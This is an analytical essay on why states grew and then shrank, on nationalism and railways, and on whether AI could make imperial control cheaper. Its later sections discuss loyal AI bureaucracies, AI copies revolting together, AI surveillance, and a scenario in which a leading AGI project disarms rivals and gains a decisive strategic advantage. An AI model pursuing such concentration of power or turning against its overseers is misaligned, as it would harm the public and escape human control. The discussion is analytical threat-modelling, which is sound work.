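The average independent state nearly doubled in area between 1816 and 1876 and then shrank over the 20th century, as Lake and O'Mahony (2004) report in *The Incredible Shrinking State*. Their figures exclude colonies, and so most of the British Empire. With colonies included, the world average rose slightly until about 1900 and then fell, most steeply after 1945. With or without colonies, the average started to fall when distance mattered less than ever before.

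The average area per state can mislead because it depends almost entirely on how many states there are. The total area hardly changes when a state splits, so the independence of Nauru, an island of 21 square kilometres, lowers the average as much as the independence of India. But Taagepera's effective number of polities, which largely ignores small states, also more than doubled between 1925 and 1995, so the independence of tiny islands does not fully explain the reversal.

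### Borders and peoples

In *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size*, Cederman, Girardin and Müller-Crepon (2023) attribute the reversal mainly to nationalism, which they define as the doctrine that state and national borders should coincide. This doctrine gives some peoples in a multinational state a reason to leave, and it gives a people divided among several states a reason to unite. Nationalism can therefore make states smaller or larger, depending on the existing borders.

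To test this, they laid digitised maps of state borders over historical maps of where ethnic groups lived. The data cover Europe from 1816 and the world from 1886. Cederman, Girardin and colleagues (2025) revised and extended the work in the book *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*.

They measure a state's ethnic division by the chance that two randomly chosen inhabitants belong to different groups:

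F = 1 − Σpᵢ²

where pᵢ is each group's share of the population. In a state with groups of 60, 30 and 10 percent, F is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 0.54. A similar index for each ethnic group gives the chance that two of its members live in different states.

The analysis has three levels. At the level of the whole system, the average F in Europe fell from above 0.6 in the early 19th century to about 0.2 in the early 21st, with big drops after the First World War and the Cold War. The world average fell from about 0.6 to 0.34. But two trends can coincide without one causing the other.

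Ethnically divided states lost territory sooner than more uniform ones. In Europe, states whose leading group also lived across the border were more likely to gain territory, though this pattern was less clear in the worldwide data. The results held before and after 1945, and when the analysis used a fixed ethnic map from the mid-19th century. So the patterns can't have arisen only because new states expelled or assimilated their minorities.

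They found no such pattern for Europe between 1490 and 1790, which suggests that ethnic diversity didn't limit states until people came to believe that each nation should have its own state. But the ethnic maps begin only in the 19th century, so any test on earlier centuries has to assume that groups had not moved much.

The third level covers border changes between pairs of states. A secession counts as ethnic if the new state's dominant group differs from the old state's, and a takeover counts as ethnic if the two states share a dominant group.

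| Type of border change | Europe, 1816–2017: ethnic / all | World, 1886–2017: ethnic / all |
|---|---|---|
| Secession, which adds a state | 34 / 40 | 133 / 136 |
| Takeover of a whole state, which removes one | 50 / 61 | 3 / 21 |
| Transfer of territory between surviving states | 52 / 105 | 45 / 102 |

In Europe, nationalism removed more states than it created over the whole period, because Germany and Italy absorbed dozens of small principalities in the 19th century. In the worldwide data, ethnic changes added 133 states and removed 3, while all other changes added 3 and removed 18. Cederman and colleagues calculate that with only the non-ethnic changes, the average state would have kept growing until the Second World War and stayed large afterwards. They don't claim that history would actually have gone this way, since the two kinds of change affected each other.

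The figure of 133 out of 136 is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly any colony that left a European empire under local rulers counts as an ethnic secession, whether a mass movement forced the Europeans out or the government in Europe decided that the colony cost too much. Most new African states also kept their colonial borders and contained many peoples, so they were hardly nation-states in the sense the theory requires.

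The comparisons between states are better evidence because they depend on which states broke up rather than on how each break is classified. But Cederman and colleagues describe their results as correlations that can't firmly establish a cause.

### Railways in minority regions

A chapter of the book, *Railroads, Separatist Mobilization, and Conflict*, comes closer to testing what better transport did. It follows ethnic minority regions across Europe from 1816 to 1945 and compares those that had just received their first railway with those that had not. The outcome is separatism, defined as an organised demand for autonomy or independence, a separatist civil war, or a successful secession.

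In an average year, about 1.1 percent of these regions saw separatism. A region's first railway raised the yearly chance of separatism by roughly 1.5 percentage points in the simplest model and by somewhat more in others. The effect appeared soon after the line opened and, if anything, weakened after about 50 years. The increase was mostly in separatist demands and civil wars, and the effect on successful secession was small and less certain.

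Governments might have built railways towards regions that were already restless, which would make railways seem to cause more separatism than they did. To test this, the researchers simulated a network for each country that would connect as many people as possible, using only the length of track built each year, the country's borders and a population map from 1830. Regions that the simulated lines reached also had more separatism, so military planning probably doesn't explain the result.

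Railways had opposite effects on separatism, depending on whom they connected. A typical improvement (one standard deviation) in journey times between a region and the capital lowered the yearly risk of separatism by about 0.8 percentage points, while the same improvement within the region raised it by about 0.3. These estimates need stronger assumptions than the main result, because they don't come from a clean comparison before and after a line opened. But they fit the Indian case well, since the telegraph wires that carried Dalhousie's orders to Bombay also connected Indians to one another.

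A railway line from the capital also joins the towns along the way, and a region's first line seems to have helped local organisers more than the state. An empire would have gained from railways if it could have linked the capital to each region without also linking the towns to each other.

The danger was greatest in large minority regions and in poor states with weak finances, above all the Russian and Ottoman empires. Richer states could set up schools and send officials where the railways went. Cermeño, Enflo and Lindvall found that railways in 19th-century Sweden helped school inspectors reach outlying districts, where enrolment rose and teaching became more nationalist. Roads, railways and schools helped France spread French through much of its countryside, but this took about a century.

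An earlier study, *From Empire to Nation-State* by Wimmer and Feinstein, found that railway density had no effect on when 145 territories became nation-states. Its units were the countries of 2001, projected back to 1816. This is a poor way to look for separatism, because nationalism had helped shape those countries' borders. The newer study is also limited, because it leaves out the British Isles and every overseas colony.

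### Other explanations

Freer trade and democracy could also have made states smaller, as Alesina and Spolaore's theory predicts, though the dates only partly fit. Most colonies became independent after 1945, when trade was freer. But Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Baltic states appeared around the end of the First World War, when trade was in disarray, and none of them gave up its independence when world trade collapsed in the 1930s.

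Lake and O'Mahony tested trade, economies of scale, differences in what people want, and type of government, and found that none of them fully explained the trend. In an earlier conference version (Lake and O'Mahony 2002), they also considered transaction costs and world culture, with the same result. They suggest instead that large federal democracies multiplied in the 19th century and smaller unitary ones in the 20th. They admit that this leaves the main question open, because it doesn't explain why the kind of democracy changed.

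The theory fits the Soviet Union better. *Accounting for the Size of Nations* compared protests for secession across 184 Soviet provinces and found strong evidence of a trade-off between the advantages of size and the disadvantages of diversity. The same evidence supports the nationalist explanation, which also predicts that diverse states will split.

The norm against conquest since 1945, which Gleditsch stresses, helps explain why small states survive, but not why they left their empires. The Habsburg and Ottoman empires had already broken up before 1945. The related idea that every people may choose its own government is older. Woodrow Wilson promoted it at the end of the First World War, and it is hard to separate from nationalism.

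War is the most serious competing explanation for why empires broke up. The Habsburg and Ottoman empires fell apart after losing the First World War, and Japan overran most of the European colonies in South-East Asia in 1941 and 1942. Indonesian nationalists declared independence two days after Japan announced its surrender. The Dutch fought to return, but gave up in 1949 after the United States threatened to cut off their aid. In 1956 American financial pressure forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt. The Soviet Union armed several movements that were fighting colonial rule. The limit therefore looks external, with two superpowers pushing weaker empires out.

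But exhaustion from the Second World War can't explain why Portugal lost its African empire, because Portugal stayed neutral. It fought three colonial wars from the 1960s until 1974, when army officers who were tired of the wars overthrew the government. Angola and Mozambique became independent the next year. Portugal's enemies had foreign weapons, so outside powers mattered here too.

Cederman and colleagues accept that war and economic trouble often set off the collapse of empires. War can explain when an empire broke up, and nationalism can explain where it split and why the parts rarely reunited. The conquered may also have caught up in technology, as Taagepera expected. By the 1960s, a guerrilla with an automatic rifle was much closer to matching a European soldier than a man with a spear had been in 1880.

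### Communication and consent

A ruler needs to know what is happening in a province and send orders there, which is a problem of communication. Enough people must also carry out the orders, or at least not resist them, which is a problem of consent. Both are internal limits, but faster messages make only the first much easier to solve.

The invented circular empire from the discussion of overextension can show the difference. Take the version without rivals, which collects 10 in taxes from each square kilometre, and add a cost r for holding down each square kilometre against its own inhabitants, wherever it lies. The best radius becomes

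R = (10 − r)/c

where c is the cost of distance.

| Situation | c | r | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow messages, little resistance | 0.01 | 0 | 1,000 km |
| Fast messages, little resistance | 0.005 | 0 | 2,000 km |
| Fast messages, organised resistance | 0.005 | 6 | 800 km |
| Fast messages, strong resistance | 0.005 | 10 | None |

In the third row, the empire is smaller than it was with slow messages, even though distance costs half as much. In the last row, no province is worth holding, however fast orders arrive. An empire might pass through the first three rows in order if its officials learned to use a new network before its opponents did. This is roughly what happened to Britain in India.

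The order in which territories left also suggests that distance was no longer the main problem. The Czech lands, whose capital Prague is about 250 km from Vienna, left the Habsburg Empire in 1918. Most of Ireland, less than a day's journey from London, left the United Kingdom in 1922. Angola, more than 5,000 km from Lisbon, stayed Portuguese until 1975. Roman conquests had followed travel time fairly closely, but these departures don't follow it at all. These are only three examples, though, and a richer or more tolerant government might have kept Prague or Dublin.

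This history is fairly good evidence that slow communication was not the only limit on empires, but much weaker evidence that consent was the limit that remained. The telegraph and the railway arrived along with mass schooling, cheap newspapers and modern rifles, so we can't test the effect of each separately. The 133 ethnic secessions are also far fewer than 133 independent tests, because most of them came in three waves, after the two world wars and at the end of the Cold War. And India left the British Empire 77 years after the telegraph cable arrived, a delay so long that a theory allowing it could fit almost any date.

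The result might also depend on who is allowed to use the network. The Soviet government had telephones, aircraft and radio, and it controlled the press far more tightly than Britain did in India. It held most of the old Russian Empire's peoples together for about 70 years. After Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship in the late 1980s, nationalist protests spread quickly from one republic to the next, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. Its economy was failing by then too, so freer communication was at most part of the cause.

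## Would AI make distant control cheaper?

The telegraph carried London's orders to India within hours, but British officials there still decided how to carry them out, and many of their clerks sympathised with the nationalists. AI might help a distant ruler more than the telegraph did, because it could replace the officials and clerks as well as speed up messages.

### Officials with no aims of their own

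In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that bureaucratic inefficiency and agency problems offset the advantages of size in human organizations. Unlike human employees, the parts of an AI system need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole. A project run by AI might therefore keep growing beyond the point where a human one would stop, and its rivals would have no disgruntled staff to bribe.

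Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, applies a similar argument to companies and states. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many industries have large economies of scale, so bigger companies should be more efficient.
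2. The cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies stop growing at some size.
3. Most of that cost comes from differences in what people want. Employees hide information that could hurt them, and managers pay for audits to find it.
4. Copies of one AGI that all serve the chief executive would share the same aims, so they could simply ask one another for the truth.
5. Companies staffed this way could grow much larger. If output were all that mattered, copies of one AGI might as well run the whole economy.

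Dai thinks some countries might see this coming and put all their productive resources under one AGI, perhaps one that serves a supreme leader.

An emperor could gain a lot from such officials. In the worked example based on Sng's model of China, an emperor with weak supervision could safely collect only 12 from an output of 200. If his officials took nothing for themselves, he could collect 60, the full 30 percent that peasants would tolerate.

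Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police force with loyal brain emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of human brains. The government could test one emulation's loyalty exhaustively, save it, and copy it billions of times. Each copy would work for a short period before a fresh copy of the same saved mind replaced it, so none would have time to change its loyalties. There might be enough copies to assign one to watch each resident. Shulman notes that such a state could use its power to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian regime.

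Robin Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values don't guarantee good coordination and can take a lot of effort to maintain. Copies that adapt to different tasks may drift apart, and what they have learned may be hard to merge. Constantly replacing them with the same saved mind would prevent the drift, but that mind might do each job worse than a specialist. An empire would then have to choose between a governor who knows the province and one whose loyalty is certain. Hanson also observes that organisms and small teams share values much more fully than nations do, which suggests that shared values are harder to maintain on a larger scale.

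Dai accepts that emulations would face this trade-off but thinks AGI copies could probably avoid it by specialising while keeping the same aims. Nobody has shown that this would work for an AI that spends years learning about one province.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling for AGI that serves its owner, but he doubted that loyalty would remove every obstacle to coordination. In his experience of large companies, coordination was hard because the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand, not because his aims clashed with his employer's. Loyal AIs might face the same problem, because explaining the whole plan to each of them could take a lot of communication.

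Dai answered with Hanson's idea that each division could run like a separate company, while a chief executive looked for the rare cases where coordinating them would be worthwhile. Persia's provinces worked somewhat like this. Shah worried that a division with no outside competitors might do badly and the company would have nothing to replace it with. But he came to think that conflicts of interest do significantly more harm than the other problems. Dai remained a little unsure, partly because Hanson thought minds with identical values can still coordinate badly.

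Shah also pointed out that the argument may not apply to a collection of AI services, each built for one task, because the services could have conflicting aims just as people do. Dai agreed, and took this as a reason to expect competition to favour a single AGI.

They disagreed most sharply about law. Shah expected existing laws to keep stopping companies from becoming too powerful, so he was more worried about governments that their people could no longer effectively control. Dai replied that some countries already have authoritarian governments, and others lack strong laws against concentrated power. Shah's argument is reassuring about companies in a working democracy, but not about a ruler who makes the laws.

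### If the AI isn't loyal

All these arguments assume that the AI reliably serves its ruler. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect AGI to reduce agency problems in government, but note that researchers still disagree about how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend.

Copies of one AI would also tend to be loyal or disloyal together. Suppose an empire has 20 human governors, each with an independent 5 percent chance of rebelling in a given decade. The chance of at least one revolt is 64 percent, but the emperor can usually send loyal governors against the rebel. If 20 copies of one AI govern the provinces instead, and the AI has the same 5 percent chance of turning against the emperor, there is a 95 percent chance of no revolt and a 5 percent chance that every province revolts at once. The average number of rebellious provinces is one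 in both cases, but an empire is much more likely to survive losing one province than losing all 20.

Using different AI systems in different provinces would reduce this risk but bring back some of the conflicts that using copies of one system was supposed to remove. The ruler would also depend on the engineers who train and maintain the AI, and would have to worry about them much as Roman emperors had to worry about their bodyguards.

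### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Even a perfectly loyal governor knows things the capital doesn't. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather all the knowledge an economy uses, because much of it concerns particular places and moments. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a late delivery and may never write it down.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's argument because it can turn local know-how into data that a headquarters can store and copy, and because it lets the headquarters process much more of that data.

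Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Contracts can't cover everything that might happen, so the three put effort into the business before they know exactly how they will share the proceeds. Owning a café gives a manager a better bargaining position and therefore a stronger reason to make that effort. The case for central ownership depends on two numbers:

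- λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together.
- α is the share of the value of that effort, between 0 and 1, that a manager could still get by running one café without headquarters.

If headquarters owns both cafés, the part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6. If each manager owns a café, it is 1/6 + α/2. The fractions come from the Shapley value, which gives each person their average contribution over every order in which the three could join the business. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when

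λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

Suppose a manager could get 20 percent of the value alone, so α is 0.2. By Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's Proposition 1, centralization is then better if joint direction makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. If α is 0.6, the threshold rises to 2.8. Headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, so centralization can be better even below the threshold.

The result changes if only the manager has the local knowledge needed to run a café. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a café whose manager has left, so ownership doesn't give headquarters a reason to work harder. It is better for the managers to own the cafés, however large λ is. This was Hayek's case for decentralization. If AI can record what a manager knows and transfer it with the café, Proposition 1 applies again.

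Headquarters may still have too much information to deal with. If it can process only K out of N branches, the condition for centralization becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Take a chain with 23 branches, as many as Persia had provinces by Marchetti and Ausubel's count, and keep α at 0.2.

| Branches headquarters can process | Value of λ above which centralization wins |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 |
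| 10 | 2.8 |
| 23 | 1.2 |

With a capacity of five, centralization is sure to win only if coordination makes effort more than five times as valuable, but with a capacity of 23, a gain of about a fifth is enough.

Some firms moved decisions to the centre long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and give away samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. This fits the model, but retail chains also grew through mergers and bulk buying, so better information can't explain all of the growth.

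Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local. AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, people may keep wanting human judges and doctors, and privacy laws may prevent firms from pooling data. They still expect AI to bring much more centralization overall, though not necessarily during a turbulent transition, when quick local reactions can be especially valuable.

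### From firms to empires

The model is about firms, and some of its assumptions fit empires badly. It assumes that headquarters and managers choose the owner together to maximize their total gain, but an emperor may prefer a poorer empire that he controls to a richer one that he doesn't.

In the model, a manager's ability to do well alone is also a reason to give him more ownership, because a café manager who could succeed independently will work harder as an owner. But a governor with that ability may secede, so an emperor has a reason to keep him weak. Rome's fourth-century prefectures were awkward to govern as separate units, so they would look inefficient in the model, but none of them broke away.

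Finally, provincial leaders can form a coalition without the capital, unlike the managers, who can't form one without headquarters. Railways helped provincial leaders do this in the 19th century, and an AI network that let provinces trade and plan together without going through the capital could have a similar effect.

Better AI can't remove signal delay, because no message travels faster than light. On Earth this delay hardly matters for government, because a signal in optical fibre takes only about a tenth of a second to travel 20,000 km, the greatest distance between any two places. It still matters for trading systems and drones that have to react within milliseconds. An enemy can also jam or cut a link.

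Delay would become a much larger problem beyond Earth. Signals can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so landers there have to act on their own, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note. For an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, 20 minutes would amount to about two weeks of human thinking, which is roughly the delay at which Marchetti and Ausubel believed empires stopped growing. Their rule did not fit the largest empires, however. Copies of an AI that start with the same aims could also act without waiting for orders, but they would learn different things between messages, and Hanson expects copies to diverge when that happens.

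### Do many AI agents work well together?

Experiments with groups of AI agents are an early test of whether shared aims are enough. An agent here is a language model that works through a task step by step and can use tools. Agents in a group usually work on the same task for the same user, so they have little reason to cheat one another.

Groups of AI agents can still fail badly. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected records of such groups at work. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection covers 1,642 records from seven systems and 14 kinds of failure, including poorly designed roles, agents working at cross purposes and inadequate checking of results. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an early version of the study tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but neither was enough. *The Six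 Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' warning that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. This supports Shah and Hanson, because these groups had trouble coordinating even though they lacked the rivalries that divide human officials.

Adding agents could make matters worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that as the number of agents grew, performance rose and then fell, while the amount of text they processed grew with the square of that number. If every agent reads a message from every other, 10 agents have 90 messages to read in total and 100 agents have 9,900. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested groups of up to 100 agents and found that the models it used mostly could not coordinate in groups of 50 or more.

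*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) solved much of this problem by replacing direct messages with a shared library called ScaleMAS. Agents publish their findings there and cite the earlier findings they used. A search favours findings that other agents have cited and returns only a limited number, so an agent doesn't have to read more per search as the group grows.

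In one test, agents looked for 20 contradictions hidden in a large set of software documents. Groups using a small open model found more each time the group doubled in size, and 128 agents found 51 percent. Two older designs found no more than 7 percent at any group size. With the stronger Claude-5-Sonnet on a harder version of the test, the score rose from 11 percent for one agent to 58 percent for eight. More agents did not always help, though. On a set of theorem-proving problems, groups had made most of their improvement by the time they reached 16 agents.

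In ScaleMAS, no agent has a special role or gives orders to another. When Qi and colleagues made each agent miss a fifth of its steps at random, a rival design with a central coordinator lost more than half of its score because it depended on the coordinator. ScaleMAS kept working even when agents missed four-fifths of their steps. So AI agents may coordinate well in large numbers without making central rule any easier, and separate provinces could use the same kind of library to cooperate without an emperor.

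OpenAI has shown that much larger groups can do difficult work. About 10,000 of its agents, working at the same time, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is more than six times as many agents as Qing China had county magistrates. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. The company told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (2026).

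The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, or about 270 each. If every agent had written to every other just once, they would have sent nearly 100 million. Most pairs therefore never exchanged a message directly, which suggests that a large group doesn't need everyone to talk to everyone.

But people did some of the coordinating. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and suggested different versions of the problem to them. It later moved agents from other problems, and its staff used its coding tool, Codex, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

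Proving a theorem is also easier to supervise than running a province. A computer can check every step of a finished proof, so a mistaken or dishonest agent can waste time but can't make a false proof pass. A ruler has no such check on a governor's report that the harvest failed. The Navier–Stokes result is good evidence that large groups of agents can work together without getting in each other's way, but it is much less informative about whether a ruler could trust them with an empire.

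### Watching the population

Honest officials would not make the population willing to obey. The history of the telegraph and the railway suggests that nationalism limited empires even after messages travelled quickly.

AI would make surveillance much cheaper. The British authorities in India had too few staff to read every nationalist newspaper, but AI could easily read them all. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to analyse camera feeds continuously, whereas police now often look at recordings only after someone reports a crime. They also expect people to use AI to hide, for example by creating false identities or complicated financial structures. This could lead to an arms race between a state trying to understand its society and people trying to stay hidden.

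China provides the best evidence so far. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition AI and found that unrest led local governments to buy more of it. To test whether the purchases worked, the study compared places when the weather made protest more likely. In that weather, places that had already bought more of the technology had less unrest than places that had bought less. Firms that won the contracts also developed more new products afterwards, so repression may have helped the AI industry.

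The weather comparison makes it less likely that calm places just happened to buy more cameras. But the study measures only visible protest, and people who stay at home may be as discontented as before. It also examines a strong state with a large police force, so the effect might not be the same in a distant province with few loyal police.

AI could also mislead a ruler about what his subjects want. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that authoritarian governments lack the free press and open criticism that would reveal their mistakes. An AI trained on distorted information may repeat the distortions and make the ruler more confident in them. Eddie Yang tested part of this idea with data on Chinese censorship in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*. People who fear punishment censor themselves, so their posts give an AI less to learn from. Yang found that AI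 censors became less accurate as repression increased, especially during crises. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem. Information from freer societies helped, but a world government would have no freer society to learn from.

These findings are compatible with *AI-tocracy*, because recognising faces is a different task from working out what people think, and people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces. AI might therefore help a ruler break up protests but leave him poorly informed about how many people would join one if they felt safe.

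Accurate information is useless if nobody acts on it. Bullock and colleagues describe an evaluation of a system that helped a tax department find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently.

The invented circular empire shows why AI's effect on resistance matters so much. Its best radius was 800 km with fast messages and organised resistance. The table assumes that AI halves the cost of distance again, to 0.0025.

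| Effect of AI on resistance | Cost of holding down each square kilometre | Best radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1,600 km |
| Surveillance weakens it | 3 | 2,800 km |
| Opponents organise better | 9 | 400 km |

In the last row, the empire's radius falls from the earlier 800 km to 400 km, which cuts its area to a quarter, even though distance costs half as much. The studies of China suggest that surveillance can weaken visible resistance, at least where the state controls the technology. We can learn little from them about an empire whose opponents have comparable AI.

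AI might also reduce how much consent a ruler needs. Past rulers depended on soldiers who would fire on a crowd and clerks who would process the arrests. If machines could do both jobs, fewer people would be able to refuse. Portuguese officers were able to bring down their government in 1974 because the state needed them to fight its colonial wars.

### Which limits would be left?

| Historical limit | What AI could change | What could remain |
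|---|---|---|
| Delay | Local copies act at once on shared instructions | Cut or jammed links, and long delays in space |
| Disloyal officials | Officials take nothing for themselves and report truthfully | A flaw that every copy shares, and disloyal engineers |
| Overload | The capital processes reports from every province | False data, and people who don't act on good data |
| Consent | Cheaper surveillance, and less need for human soldiers and clerks | Hidden discontent, and opponents who also use AI |
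| Succession | A ruler's instructions outlast the ruler | A struggle over who commands the AI |

The telegraph had already removed most of the delay, so AI would probably help most by providing loyal officials and letting the capital handle more information. Those gains could be very large for an empire like Qing China, where officials may have kept more money than reached the treasury.

Succession might become less frequent but more dangerous. Many Chinese emperors reigned only briefly, and each change of ruler gave generals and relatives a chance to seize power. An AI administration could keep collecting taxes and guarding the frontier while the heirs argued. If the AI itself ruled, it wouldn't grow old, but a better version that replaced it might not keep its aims, as with a human heir.

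A human ruler would still need an heir, and the heir would need authority over the AI. A Roman general who wanted the throne had to win over his own legions and then defeat the legions that stayed loyal to the emperor. If one set of credentials controlled every official and soldier, a usurper might only have to persuade or threaten the few people who held them. The ruler could make this harder by dividing the credentials among several people, much as Persia and China divided power within their provinces. But those people would have to agree before the empire could act.

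## Would rivals still limit a state run with AI?

A ruler with loyal AI officials might hold far more territory than any past emperor, unless the neighbours had equally good AI. Rivals who stayed close behind could keep limiting one another, as the states of Europe did. But an AI project that pulled far ahead might meet no effective resistance and could create the first state without rivals.

### If rivals keep up

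In the invented circular empire from the discussion of overextension, halving the cost of control raised the best radius from 800 to about 1,825 km. If AI halved that cost, rivals with their own AI could eliminate the empire's surplus by raising its frontier cost from 1,600 to 3,750 per kilometre. Its best radius would then be 1,500 km, still almost twice the original. Any further increase in the frontier cost would make the empire unaffordable at every size.

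The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and most tests put them several months apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put China's DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is newer but covers only cybersecurity skills. It found that China's GLM-5.3 performed as well as the leading closed models (those the public can't download) had six to seven months earlier.

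Test scores make the gap look smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports 2.7 percent, from Stanford's AI Index. These figures can be consistent with a lag of several months. If the best score rises by 5 percent a year, a 3 percent gap equals about seven months of progress.

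The gap also varies by task. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 overtook leading American models in a ranking for building web pages. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. The same month, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

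China may find it hard to close the gap because it has far fewer chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) says that export controls and a crackdown on copying American models could widen the gap to nine months. Public comparisons can miss models that a company keeps for its own use, which might matter most if AI began to improve itself.

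### Small states and separatists

AI can spread much faster than earlier military technology. Chinese companies release many of their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a congressional report which found that American startups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The report's two chairmen warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

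The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, explains that users can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products, which makes copies hard to trace. The report also accuses Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. If the accusation is true, a leading company helps its rivals catch up whenever it sells access to its best model. The committees' chairmen were arguing for restrictions and for an American alternative, so they had reason to stress the danger.

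Even a model that its developer tries to restrict may not stay unique for long. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a downloadable model had similar abilities. They noted that the downloadable model can help defenders as well as attackers.

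A province that wanted independence could therefore get AI only months behind the capital's without its own laboratory. Small groups can already do a lot of damage with such models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days, using an open-source tool and a DeepSeek model. But separatists have to hold territory and collect taxes, and the bank breaches are little evidence of whether AI would help them do that.

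They would also need chips. The United States and China have about 82 percent of the computing power in Bogaart and colleagues' figures. A capital that can run 10,000 copies of a model has far more help than a rebel province that can run ten copies of the same model. The capital might also control the province's electricity and data centres. Access to new versions could also end, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign use of its most advanced models.

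Whether small states survive depends largely on whether AI favours defence. In the earlier example of Boulding's model, better transport let state A bring a strength of 75 against state B's 60 and conquer B. If AI also adds 20 to the defender's strength, B has 80 and survives. If AI only makes both states stronger by the same proportion, B still falls. Large states with similar AI could therefore keep containing one another while absorbing their smaller neighbours.

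### If one project pulls far ahead

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that its author presents as work in progress, describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without ever setting out to. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The project learns how to make its AGI pursue the aims it chooses. By default, its governing board then controls the AGI and all the later systems that the project builds.
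2. The AGI sets off a large intelligence explosion, which quickly leads to superintelligence.
3. The project uses its lead to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.
4. Unless other countries check it quickly, the project has a decisive strategic advantage. It can give power back, but only if it chooses to.

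Forethought calls the third step speculative but plausible. The outcome is more likely if the explosion is fast, lasts a long time and doesn't depend on anyone outside the project. Forethought claims only that nobody can yet rule out these conditions.

The current gap between American and Chinese models shows why speed matters so much. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate, one is L months behind the other, and capability doubles every T months. The leader's advantage is then

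advantage = 2^(L/T)

For a lag of seven months, this gives:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 11 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a lag that hardly matters when progress is slow could become decisive in an intelligence explosion. When weapons changed slowly, an empire's neighbours could take decades to copy them and still catch up. The seven-month lag could also shrink if the follower copied the leader's discoveries, or grow if the leader's AI was doing most of its research.

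The leader's advantage also depends on how long the explosion continues. If the leader soon reached a ceiling, the follower would reach it seven months later and the advantage would disappear. The leader would have only those seven months to do something its rivals couldn't undo.

That may be too little time to build the equipment needed for conquest. A superintelligence might design a new army in a day, but somebody would still have to mine the metal and build the factories. Forethought accepts that bottlenecks could slow progress and give competitors time to catch up. This objection applies less to sabotage and persuasion, which need much less hardware.

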